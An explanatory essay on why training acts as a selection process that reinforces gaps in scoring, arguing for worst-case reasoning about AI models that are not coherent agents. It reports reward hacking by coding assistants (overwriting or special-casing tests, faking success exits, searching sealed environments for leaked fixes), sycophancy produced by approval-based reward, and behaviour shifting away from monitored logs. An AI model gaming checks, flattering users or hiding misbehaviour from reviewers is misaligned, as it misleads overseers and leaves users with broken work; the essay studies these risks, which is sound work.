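# Training and selection as adversaries: worst-case reasoning about AI models that are not coherent agents

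## How models are trained and where objectives go wrong

In AI safety, worst-case reasoning means judging an AI system's design by the most damaging case the assumptions allow, rather than by its average performance. Researchers usually justify it by the possibility of scheming, in which a model has its own goal, knows that developers are training or testing it, and behaves well for now so that it can pursue that goal later. Worst-case reasoning can also be justified when the model is only a loose collection of habits. Training is a search for whatever scores well, and developers repeat the search many times with changes, so it can find a mistake in the scoring rule and build that mistake into the model.

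### Gradient descent

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters and written together as $\theta$. Given some text, it returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training starts from a loss, $L(\theta)$, a single number that is high when the model does badly on a batch of examples. In pre-training, the first stage, the examples are ordinary text, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

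Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The training program computes the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$, which gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. It then moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the length of the step. In a toy model with one parameter and the loss $(\theta - 3)^2$, the loss and gradient at $\theta = 5$ are both 4. With $\alpha = 0.1$, one step moves the parameter to 4.6 and reduces the loss to 2.56. Real training repeats this calculation thousands of times over billions of parameters. $L$ has to reflect anything the developers care about, because a step does not correct or protect what $L$ leaves out.

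### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a way to score answers, whereas next-token prediction needs a text to imitate. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows pre-training, illustrates RL with a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The thermostat switches the heater at random at first, and over many trials it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. A language model responds to a question instead of a room's temperature, and its action is usually a whole written answer.

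The Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of one such run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model writes 16 answers, and one training step covers 32 questions, which makes 512 answers. A program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, and a formula compares it with the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

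The result, $A_i$, is the answer's advantage. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. In its simplest form the direction of the step is

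$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ A \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $J$ is the expected reward, which the step tries to increase. Putting a minus sign in front of the objective turns it into a loss, as Lambert notes, and the machinery of gradient descent takes over from there. Practical versions add brakes. DeepSeek's caps how far one update can shift the probability of an answer and charges a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, though many recent recipes for training models to reason, on Lambert's account, leave the penalty out.

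The reward enters this formula only as a number. The gradient is computed through the model's probabilities, not through the marking program, so developers can use any marking program, which is a large part of the method's appeal. For the same reason, the formula has no term for how an answer earned its mark. The method is also powerful. Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million marked answers, the accuracy of DeepSeek's first model of this kind on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

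### A coding assistant and its tests

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers usually build exercises for training a coding assistant to repair software. They take a public project as it stood before a bug was fixed, give the model the bug report, and keep a set of tests that fail on the old code and pass once the real fix is applied. The model edits files and runs commands, then a program runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass.

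The developers want the assistant to repair the code correctly. This is the intended goal, which is what they want the model to do, whether or not they can measure it. Training optimizes the score, a measurable stand-in for that goal, which here is whether the tests pass. The two usually agree. But if the exercise lets the assistant edit the test files, it can replace a failing test with one that always passes, and the marking program will report success on code that is still broken.

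Overwriting the tests is one of a set of behaviours, called a gap, that score higher than they should under the intended goal. The same exercise can allow others. Gui's list of known tricks includes writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, and making the program exit early with a status that signals success. Some behaviours in a gap involve no trick. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports that some of DeepSeek's coding problems came with too few test cases to cover everything a correct program must do, so a half-right program could pass.

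Reward hacking is getting a high score through a gap in the scoring without doing the intended task. For example, the assistant might make 16 attempts to fix a bug, of which three are honest repairs, one overwrites the test file, and 12 fail. By the arithmetic above, the four passing attempts each earn 1 and have an advantage of +1.73, so the update reinforces all four. Gui writes that training reinforces the hack "just as it would reinforce a real solution".

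Changing the score may not help, since a new score brings its own gap. Because those tests were thin, the DeepSeek engineers trained a reward model, a second neural network that estimated how good a program was, and used its estimate as the reward instead of pass or fail. This worked better on their in-house problems. The next year, *DeepSeek-R1* instead used fixed rules and test cases for reasoning tasks, on the ground that large-scale RL tends to find ways to hack neural reward models. Both decisions look sensible for their circumstances, and together they suggest that developers can choose which gap to accept more often than they can avoid one.

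Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Testing on fresh examples of the same task exposes overfitting. It doesn't expose the over-optimization of a flawed score, because the model gets better at earning that score on fresh examples too, even though the score no longer tracks the goal. For example, an assistant that had memorized its training projects would fail on a new project, but one that had learned to overwrite tests would still score well if it could edit the test files. Trying it on a thousand new projects marked in the same way would not reveal the problem.

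Researchers have to grade solutions differently to detect hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measures it with ImpossibleBench, a collection of coding problems with tests altered to contradict the task description. A solution that follows the description fails such a test, so a pass counts as evidence of hacking.

### The slower loop around training

Developers rarely stop after one training run. They, or AI systems working for them, repeat an outer loop called developer iteration, in which they change something about the training, look at test results and keep what did best.

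OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop as it ran for GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Staff tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one candidate, ran it through a set of evaluations, let experts try it, and then gave it to a small share of users to compare with the old version. The company had released five major updates this way in about a year. This loop is very slow compared with the thousands of RL steps in a single run, but each iteration can change the whole training process, including the reward.

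On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Among other changes to training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. The evaluations generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no evaluation for flattery, and it went ahead with the release. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

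In this case, users' approval served as both a reward during training and a measure in the trial before launch. Flattery can win approval without being useful, so a trial that relied on approval was poorly suited to detecting the flattery that the training reward had helped to produce.

The coding assistant's developers could make the same mistake. Suppose they compare two recipes by the share of tests that pass, and they keep the second because it scores higher, which it does because it produces an assistant that overwrites tests more often. No one on the team has decided in favour of overwriting tests, and perhaps no one has noticed it. This is an example of selection pressure, the tendency of a process to keep and multiply whatever scores well, whether or not anyone intends the result. The word "selection" fits an RL step and the outer loop fairly directly, since both have rival candidates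 and the better-scoring ones prevail. It fits pre-training more loosely, because gradient descent adjusts one model there rather than choosing from a pool of candidates.

One protection is a held-out test, whose results have influenced neither training nor the developers' choices. A test is no longer held out once a team has used it to pick a training recipe. Lambert writes that the leading laboratories "hillclimb by focusing on a few key evaluations" and that groups keep some evaluations independent but don't disclose which.

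### Two pictures of the finished model

Researchers work with two rather different pictures of what this training process produces.

A model can be described as a coherent agent, which has a goal and beliefs about the world and chooses the actions it expects to serve that goal best. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, formalizes this as an agent that maximizes utility, a number assigned to outcomes. It also justifies this description on practical grounds, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, because ascribing goals to an AI agent is often a useful way to predict what it will do. When an agent books the wrong flight, for example, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

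In the other picture, a model's behaviour comes from many heuristics rather than from one stable goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes these as competing heuristics that emerge in training and become active in different contexts.

The two pictures predict different behavior if the coding assistant is moved to a project where the test files are read-only. A coherent agent with the goal of passing tests would look for another way to pass them. It might tamper with the program that runs the tests, and it might hold back while a reviewer was watching. A bundle of rules that includes "when a test keeps failing, edit the test" would behave less consistently. It might try to edit the locked file a few times before another rule, such as ordinary debugging, takes over. It might also overwrite a test in a hobby project where nobody is scoring the work and the edit gains nothing. Knowing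 a coherent agent's goal would therefore help an observer predict a good deal about its behavior in new situations, while a bundle's good conduct in one setting would be much weaker evidence about the next.

Current models seem to lie somewhere in between. According to research reviewed in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), larger models have more consistent preferences, but even capable models are substantially incoherent, and their personas drift over long sessions. Coherence is a matter of degree. Respondents to a small survey restated in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) were asked how well an entity's behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and to what degree it is not "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

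It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is coherently pursuing a goal or following a learned routine. Gui gave recent coding models 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects, in a sealed environment from which he had removed every later version of the code. Nearly every model searched for the finished fix anyway. Typically, a model first made an honest attempt, and when that stalled it searched the project's version history, then the raw storage beneath the history, then the whole disk. This persistence suggests a coherent agent, but different models used similar sequences of commands and the attempts clustered on the hardest tasks, which suggests a routine triggered by being stuck. Gui calls the behaviour a learned shortcut, acquired in training exercises that leaked the answer. That is plausible, but the records of the runs cannot settle it because they don't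 show how developers trained the models.

A model that is a bundle of heuristics can still be dangerous. *Misalignment or misuse?* points out that training selects heuristics for their usefulness, and some dangerous behaviours are useful.

### Average case and worst case

An engineer designing a footbridge sizes the beams for the four hundred people who will stand on it at once during a fireworks display, even if only twenty are on it at a typical moment. The average load helps her estimate wear and plan maintenance, but it is little help in predicting the load that evening. If $h(x)$ is the harm done in case $x$, average-case reasoning uses the expected harm $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[h(x)]$, where $D$ describes how often each case occurs. Worst-case reasoning uses the maximum harm $\max_{x \in X} h(x)$, where $X$ is the set of cases that the assumptions allow. The result depends heavily on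 the choice of $X$, which for the engineer includes a full crowd but excludes a meteorite strike.

Worst-case design takes a lot of effort, and for many purposes the average is the better guide. But the average is reliable only if the frequencies in $D$ stay fixed, and each RL step is meant to change them by making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Suppose the coding assistant accidentally overwrites the tests in one of every thousand attempts at the start of training. This is a small defect on average, but it can become more common during training if those attempts score well.

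People who plan for the worst often have an adversary in mind. A locksmith attends to the weakest window because burglars look for it. A scheming model would give AI developers a similar reason to plan for the worst, since it could look for weak points in their tests of it. But suppose the coding assistant is a bundle of heuristics with no plan. Its developers want the bug fixed, and the update rule is just arithmetic. If training still keeps producing overwritten tests, who or what is the opponent?

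## Chance, selection and intent: three sources of failure

Overwritten tests can keep appearing even when nobody is working against the developers. A particular case can occur by chance, because a search for high scores selected it, or because an opponent chose it on purpose. The difference matters because a flaw in a score that is harmless when cases occur by chance can be serious when a search selects them.

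### Three definitions

Let $x$ be something the model might do, such as repairing the code or overwriting the tests. Write $u(x)$ for its value under the intended goal and $s(x)$ for its score. The error in the score is

$$e(x) = s(x) - u(x)$$

which is positive when the score overrates $x$, as it does throughout the gap.

Under chance, circumstances draw $x$ from a fixed distribution $D$, and the number to watch is the expected error:

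$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[e(x)] = \sum_x D(x)\, e(x)$$

Here $D(x)$ is the probability of $x$. $D$ must not depend on $e$, which means that a mistake in the score doesn't make any behaviour more common. For example, a server that crashes in one run out of a thousand, whatever the assistant is doing, causes failures of this kind.

Under selection, the case that occurs is the one with the highest score among those the search has tried:

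$$x_{\text{sel}} = \arg\max_{x \in R} s(x)$$

$R$ is the set of behaviours that the search tries, and $\arg\max$ selects the one with the highest score. The relevant error is now $e(x_{\text{sel}})$, the error in that behaviour's score. Since $s(x) = u(x) + e(x)$, a behaviour can score highest because it is good or because it is overrated, and the ranking does not distinguish between the two cases.

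Under intent, an opponent picks the case that suits it best:

$$x_{\text{int}} = \arg\max_{x \in X} w(x, d)$$

$X$ is the set of actions the opponent can take, $d$ is the defence it faces, and $w$ measures how well the result serves the opponent. $w$ is money for a thief and harm to the defender, $h(x, d)$, for a saboteur. The formula includes $d$ because an opponent can study the defence before acting. A defender who expects a saboteur therefore looks for the defence that minimises the worst-case harm, $\min_d \max_{x \in X} h(x, d)$.

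Invented numbers for the coding assistant show how much the three can differ. Suppose the score is the share of tests that pass, and a perfect reviewer could assign a value to each result.

| What the assistant does | Share of attempts before training | Value $u$ | Score $s$ | Error $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs half of the fault | about 70% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Repairs nearly all of it | about 30% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
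| Overwrites the tests | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deletes the company's live data | 0.0001% | −100 | 0 | 100 |

The expected error is about 0.0011, and a reviewer who read a hundred attempts would probably see nothing wrong. Selection for high scores leads to overwriting the tests, where the error is 1, roughly 900 times the average. A saboteur would delete the data, which has the largest error in the table. Selection leads only to errors that help produce a high score, so it does not lead to deletion, which scores nothing.

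None of the formulas describes gradient descent exactly. Chance describes the supply of examples in pre-training, because the batches come from a collection of text that does not change in response to the model. It doesn't describe the resulting parameters, since the steps push them towards a lower loss. Selection describes that movement better, though only loosely in pre-training, which has no pool of candidates. The selection formula also assumes that the search reaches the best candidate in $R$, while gradient descent takes small steps and may stop well short of it. Intent fits worst, because the update rule is directed only at the score, and information about the developers' defences affects it only through the marks.

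### Wiener's two devils

The distinction between disorder and a deliberate opponent is much older than language models. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1954) described science as a game against disorganization and asked which of two devils the scientist is playing. He named one after the Manichaeans, who saw evil as a power in its own right, and the other after Augustine, who saw it as only the absence of good. The Manichaean devil wants to win, so he bluffs, keeps his policy secret, and changes it as soon as anyone begins to work it out. The Augustinian devil is disorder itself. Scientists may need all their resources to uncover it, but it does not then change its policy to confuse them again.

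Wiener concluded that a physicist's best moments govern the work, because the physicist has time to try things and can tolerate mistakes. A chess player's worst moments matter more, because the opponent will punish a single slip. Wiener also argued that assuming that nature is malicious, just to be safe, wastes effort on "shadow-boxing with ghosts". That remains a good objection to worst-case reasoning wherever nothing concentrates the failures.

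The update rule in training is Augustinian by Wiener's test, because it performs the same arithmetic whatever the developers have discovered. But its results can change each time the developers repair the score, which can look to them very much like a change of policy.

Peter Krcah's attempt to breed virtual creatures that could jump shows the pattern. It is one of the first-hand accounts in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) of evolving programs that surprised their makers. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall, motionless towers. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started nearest the ground. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times better, but when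 he watched them, he saw long poles with heavy heads. They kicked their foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without jumping.

That program did not detect the repair. The search maximized one score before the repair and another after it, and the highest-scoring body changed. In the notation above, replacing $s$ changes $x_{\text{sel}}$, even though the rule for finding it stays the same. An exploit that the developers find and remove stays removed, as Wiener would expect, but they still have to ask what now scores highest, which a physicist who has understood a source of error seldom has to do.

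Wiener came close to describing this third devil himself, but he kept to two. He noted that when medicine seems to have beaten a disease, the germ may mutate in ways that look like a deliberate attempt to undo the victory. He treated this as an exception that physicists could fortunately ignore. Elsewhere in the book, he explained that Darwin's natural selection and a learning machine proposed by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby appear purposeful simply because some patterns last longer than others. He also observed that people who hold the Augustinian view easily slip into a covert belief in an enemy. This is hard to avoid when people describe a model as cheating.

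### Satan's computer

Security engineers have to assume a cunning opponent. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) is about cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages that a cash machine or a television decoder uses to establish whom it is dealing with. Many consist of only two to five messages, but their designers still get them wrong, because an attacker may control the network and alter messages at will. Anderson and Needham describe such a network as giving answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrast it with Murphy's computer, an ordinary computer on which things go wrong without anyone intending it.

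Their examples differ in how much cunning an attack needs. One prepayment electricity meter accepted tokens that protected the number of units bought but left the tariff code unprotected. A token with a tariff of a fraction of a cent would keep the meter running almost forever. A mindless search could probably have found this flaw by trying altered tokens and keeping whichever bought the most electricity.

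The attack on a protocol that Needham helped design in 1978 takes six messages in the right order. When Alice starts a conversation with the attacker, he poses as Alice to Bob and passes each one's answers to the other until Bob accepts him as Alice. The early messages gain him nothing by themselves, so a search that rewarded only a completed break-in would get little guidance along the way. No one reported the flaw for seventeen years, which suggests that it was hard to find even for people who were looking.

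Training falls somewhere between these two computers. Faults on Murphy's machine do not cluster anywhere in particular, whereas training concentrates behaviour where the scoring is too generous. But training does not time that behaviour to do the most damage. An assistant that has learned to overwrite tests will do so even on a trivial project if the situation triggers the habit, while an attacker would wait for a release that mattered. Defences that depend on attacks being rare and well timed, such as guarding only the important releases, therefore work poorly against selection. Ordinary monitoring works better, provided the monitor can recognize the behaviour.

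### What the adversary knows

Computer scientists who study online algorithms distinguish between adversaries more finely. An online algorithm has to handle each request as it arrives, without seeing later ones, as a taxi dispatcher does. To judge one, theorists imagine an adversary that picks requests to make the algorithm do as badly as possible compared with a planner who knew the whole sequence in advance. If the algorithm makes random choices, how badly it can do depends heavily on what the adversary knows about them.

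An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm's code but never sees how the random choices turn out, so it may as well write down all the requests beforehand. An adaptive online adversary sees the earlier choices but must commit to its own next move before it learns the next one. An adaptive offline adversary knows everything, including the random numbers still to come. If $\sigma$ is the sequence of requests, $r$ the random choices and $c$ the resulting cost, the weakest and strongest of these adversaries achieve

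$$\max_\sigma \mathbb{E}_r[c(\sigma, r)] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_\sigma c(\sigma, r)\right]$$

An adversary that knows the reviewer's random choices in advance escapes at least as often as an oblivious one, which doesn't know them. Suppose a reviewer reads one of ten work logs at random, and an adversary has to hide one bad act in one of them. An oblivious adversary escapes nine times in ten, but one that knows which log will be read always escapes, so choosing at random doesn't help the reviewer against it.

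Reinforcement learning resembles the adaptive online adversary in its timing. The model writes each answer before the marking program runs, and the update then uses the mark, so later answers depend on how earlier checks turned out. If the reviewer always reads the third log and penalizes any bad behaviour in it, training can shift that behaviour into the other nine. Choosing the log at random leaves no such pattern for training to fit, although training still responds to the overall odds of a penalty.

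The resemblance doesn't go much further. The adversaries in this theory know the algorithm's code, consider every possible sequence and maximize the algorithm's cost. Gradient descent adjusts a model to raise its score on a sample of attempts. A guarantee against an adaptive adversary would also hold against training if it covered everything the model could do, but it would probably demand more of developers than guarding against selection alone.

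### Digital organisms that stopped replicating

If selection is a separate source of failure, it should be able to get something past a test repeatedly even when nothing involved could intend to evade the test. One account in Lehman and colleagues' collection comes close to a controlled demonstration of this.

Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates. These organisms are small programs that copy themselves, with random mutations, and compete for the resources to do so. They could run their code faster, and so replicate faster, by performing certain computing tasks. Faster replication would have made his results harder to interpret, so Ofria tried to prevent it. After every mutation, the system halted and ran the new organism alone in a separate test environment to see how fast it copied itself. It deleted any mutant that was quicker than its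 parent.

Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The population had evolved to stop replicating when it received those inputs, so its members looked dead in the test. If the system measured parents in the same way, parent and mutant would both register zero, and the mutant would pass however fast it replicated elsewhere.

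Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time. If an organism performs a task with probability $p$, its chance of skipping the task in the test and then performing it on a given later occasion is $p(1-p)$. This chance is zero if the organism always or never performs the task, and greatest when $p = 1/2$. Ofria finally solved the problem by no longer relying on a separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, as it ran, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

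Mutation varied the code. The set-up selected for a product, which serves as the score here:

$$s(x) = q(x)\, r(x)$$

where $q(x)$ is organism $x$'s chance of passing the test and $r(x)$ its replication rate afterwards. Ofria had expected $q$ to be zero for any organism that was faster than its parent. The organisms that spread were those for which that expectation was wrong.

No organism knew it was being tested, and none could hold back now for a later gain or prepare for Ofria's next fix. He discovered the problem because replication rates rose in the main population, where he was measuring them. An opponent with something to protect would have hidden that rise as well as the test result, but the set-up did not reward concealment outside the test.

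In a second account from the collection, a system for repairing software by evolution scored each candidate program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave full marks to that candidate and all its rivals. This shows the lack of intent even more clearly, because a schemer trying to win would be unlikely to give its rivals perfect scores too.

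These are cases of evolution, which is a different process from training a model. But a reinforcement-learning step has rough counterparts to all three of the conditions for evolution that Lehman and colleagues cite from Dennett: replication, variation and differences in fitness.

### Malaria parasites that the test misses

Ofria could rewrite his own test in an afternoon, but medicine has met the same problem on a much larger scale. Most rapid tests used in Africa for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, detect a protein called HRP2 and also react to a similar protein, HRP3. A parasite that has lost the genes for both, *pfhrp2* and *pfhrp3*, can infect a patient without turning the test positive. Since 2010 the World Health Organization has recommended testing before treatment, so a patient with a false negative may go home untreated, and mosquitoes can carry the parasite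 to someone else.

*Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (2021) reports a survey of 12,572 people along Ethiopia's borders with Eritrea, Sudan and South Sudan. It estimates that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of *falciparum* cases because of *pfhrp2* deletions. The genetic evidence suggests that parasites lost *pfhrp3* several times independently, and that one *pfhrp2* deletion then spread recently through all the regions sampled. The paper attributes this to strong selection by testing and treatment. Such selection can happen without any planning, even though the title's phrase "evolving to escape" suggests intent.

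Local figures can be far higher. *Local variability in Pfhrp2 and Pfhrp3 gene deletions prevalence*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2024, gives *pfhrp2* deletion rates of 62.8% in Eritrea and 51.4% in Ethiopia's Amhara region. *Molecular, Transcriptomic, and Proteomic Characterization of Plasmodium Infections that Evade Detection* describes a small study at clinics in the Ethiopian town of Mizan Aman, where the rapid test missed 26 of 29 infections that a laboratory DNA test had found. In 27 of the 29, the parasites had lost both genes.

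*Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* shows that parasites without the genes were already circulating there in 2009, before the tests came into wide use. The tests did not cause the deletions, but they gave those parasites an advantage because infections that lacked the protein went untreated. In the product above, $q$ is the chance that an infection escapes the test and $r$ is how much it then spreads.

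Heavy testing does not always have this effect. Kenya introduced rapid tests nationwide in 2012, and they now account for more than 60% of diagnoses. *Low prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 gene deletions* examined 350 stored Kenyan samples, some from 2003–2005 and others from 2013–2017, and found *pfhrp2* deletions in only about one (0.3%). Selection can only multiply variants that exist, and suitable ones may have been scarce there. The deletion may also have given parasites less of an advantage. Where people often carry several strains at once, one intact strain turns the test positive, and treatment then reaches the strain with the deletion too. Five years may also have been too short for deletions to spread.

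The worldwide pattern also needs careful interpretation. The review's pooled rates are 35% for the Americas, 9% for Africa and 3% for Asia, but results vary so widely between studies that these averages mean little for any one place. Researchers identified the first deleted strains in Peru in 2010, only two years after reliable tests became available. Testing had little time to spread them, so chance or local history may explain much of the American figure. The case for selection rests mainly on the Horn of Africa, where genetic evidence points to a recent expansion.

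A parasite cannot perceive a test, delete a gene in order to evade it, or restore the gene once the deletion becomes a disadvantage. A test for a different protein should catch at least some of the strains with the deletion, because ten of the samples from Mizan Aman contained detectable fragments of another parasite protein, lactate dehydrogenase. A human opponent who heard about the new test could start preparing before it was in use, but the parasite population can respond only after test results have begun to determine which infections are treated, and only if some parasite happens to carry a mutation that helps.

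## The argument for worst-case reasoning without a coherent agent

Malaria parasites and Ofria's digital organisms got past tests that they had no means of understanding. If training has a similar effect on AI models, developers have a reason for worst-case reasoning that doesn't depend on scheming. The argument has five steps:

1. Every practical score has gaps.
2. Training and developer iteration search for high scores.
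3. They therefore find and reinforce the gaps that raise the score.
4. None of this needs a model with a stable goal.
5. So a low average error, measured before the search, does not show that a score is safe to optimize.

### Gaps in practical scores

When a score comes from running code on a fixed set of test inputs, there is provably a gap between the score and the intended goal. Most useful programs have to handle many more inputs than any test set contains, so a program can pass by looking up the right output for each test input and returning nonsense for everything else. Adding tests makes such a program longer and harder to find by chance, but never rules it out. Nobody can give the same proof for scores from human raters. Still, a rater looks at an answer for a few minutes, while the intended goal usually concerns what happens when somebody relies on it.

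For some scores, the gap is negligible. The rules of Go determine who has won, and winning is all that the developers of a Go program want from it. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs comes close, though a person still has to state the right theorem. The claim about practical scores applies to work whose quality no rule determines, such as maintainable software or good advice. It also leaves open how large the gap is, which can be minor, as when a test suite overlooks one obscure date format.

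### From a high score to a reinforced gap

Training and developer iteration both favour high scores, but neither searches exhaustively. Reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained model, which already imitates much honest human work. Developers also read a model's answers and reject versions they dislike for reasons the scores don't measure. These limits slow the search and may prevent it from reaching some gaps, but the score doesn't steer it away from them.

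In her appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra discusses powerful models that might play "the training game", which means doing whatever earns the most reward, honest or not. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects such a model to pass up reward, because they are claiming to understand a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short. She would want to see researchers predict such shortfalls correctly many times before she felt reassured.

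That seems right for a gap that the model has already come across. It is too strong as a general rule, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model does during training. For example, an assistant that never edits a test file is never rewarded for editing one. The argument therefore covers only the gaps that a search can find, given what it samples and what its score measures.

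### Models without a stable goal

Training updates depend on an answer's score, not on how the answer earned it, so training reinforces an assistant that overwrites a test out of habit just as much as one that does it as part of a plan. This is the main support for the claim that selection can work without a coherent agent.

How coherent today's models are is a separate question, and an empirical one. Hägele and four colleagues measured one aspect of it in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which does not:

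$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Incoherence ranges from 0, where the model goes wrong in the same way every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no consistent direction. On their coding tasks, the researchers scored each test 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed, and compared the results with a score of 1 on every test. If the code passes a given test in a share $p$ of attempts, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the incoherence for that test is $p$. It is therefore 0 for code that always fails and 0.9 for code that fails one time in ten.

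The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts per question.

*The Hot Mess of AI* found that the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the less consistent their errors became. This held across all the tasks and models tested, and the researchers' own summary calls it their most robust finding. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were substantially less consistent in attempts with more reasoning than the median than in the rest, although accuracy was about the same.

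Even that comparison has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer chains of reasoning can make more answer choices look plausible. That would be a property of the questions and would reveal little about the models.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate each step of a program that minimizes a simple function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so a greater share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

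RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, replies that in most of the experiments coherence stayed level or rose as models grew. He also objects to the word "incoherence", because a model that almost never errs can score near 1, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores 0. One of the researchers agreed that the name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term.

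Hägele and colleagues infer that reward hacking and badly specified goals deserve relatively more attention, compared with the danger of a model that perfectly pursues a goal nobody trained it to have. They split bias again:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first part is the model's average departure from the training objective, and the second is the objective's departure from what its designers intended. Better models may reduce variance and the first part towards zero, but they don't fix a faulty objective. The researchers believed their own tasks had no meaningful fault of this kind, so the inference is a reasonable conjecture that their experiments didn't test.

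The coding assistant shows how selection can turn variance into bias. Suppose that before training it overwrites the tests in one attempt out of a thousand. If each overwriting counts as an error, 99.9% of that error is variance. If training then reinforces the habit until it appears in every attempt, all of the error is bias, and the model may have no more of a goal than it had at the start. Inconsistency helps this happen, because this kind of reinforcement learning depends on attempts that earn different rewards. When all 16 answers to a question earn the same reward, none of them has a positive advantage and the reward gives the update no direction.

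None of these figures can show whether a model has an open-ended goal. Bias measures distance from a known target, and open-ended safety questions, such as how to respond to a shutdown, have no agreed right answer. For those questions, the researchers could measure only how widely the answers varied. But varied actions can serve a single purpose, as when a salesman tries a different pitch on every customer, and a mindless habit of overwriting tests would look perfectly consistent without serving any goal. A scheming model that answered every test question correctly would also have no error to divide into bias and variance. RobertM complains that the study more or less excludes such models by assumption.

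Exploiting some gaps probably requires coherence. The attack on Needham's protocol took six messages in the right order, and a model that loses track after two would not complete it. But an inconsistent model can still be formidable. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein, one of the five researchers, had earlier proposed that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that rule, a model with three times another's capability and half its coherence is still one and a half times as effective. Selection can therefore reinforce a simple exploit in a model that has no stable goal, though such a model may be unable to carry out long and delicate exploits.

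### Why a low average error is not enough

Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, gives a simple account of what a search does to a small probability. Take a million random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A number picked at random has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which is the chance of being more than 4 away from the mean in either direction.) The largest of the million almost certainly exceeds 4. If a single draw has probability $p$ of exceeding a threshold, the chance that the largest of $n$ draws does so is

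$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With 16 draws this is still only 0.05%, but with 100,000 it is 96%.

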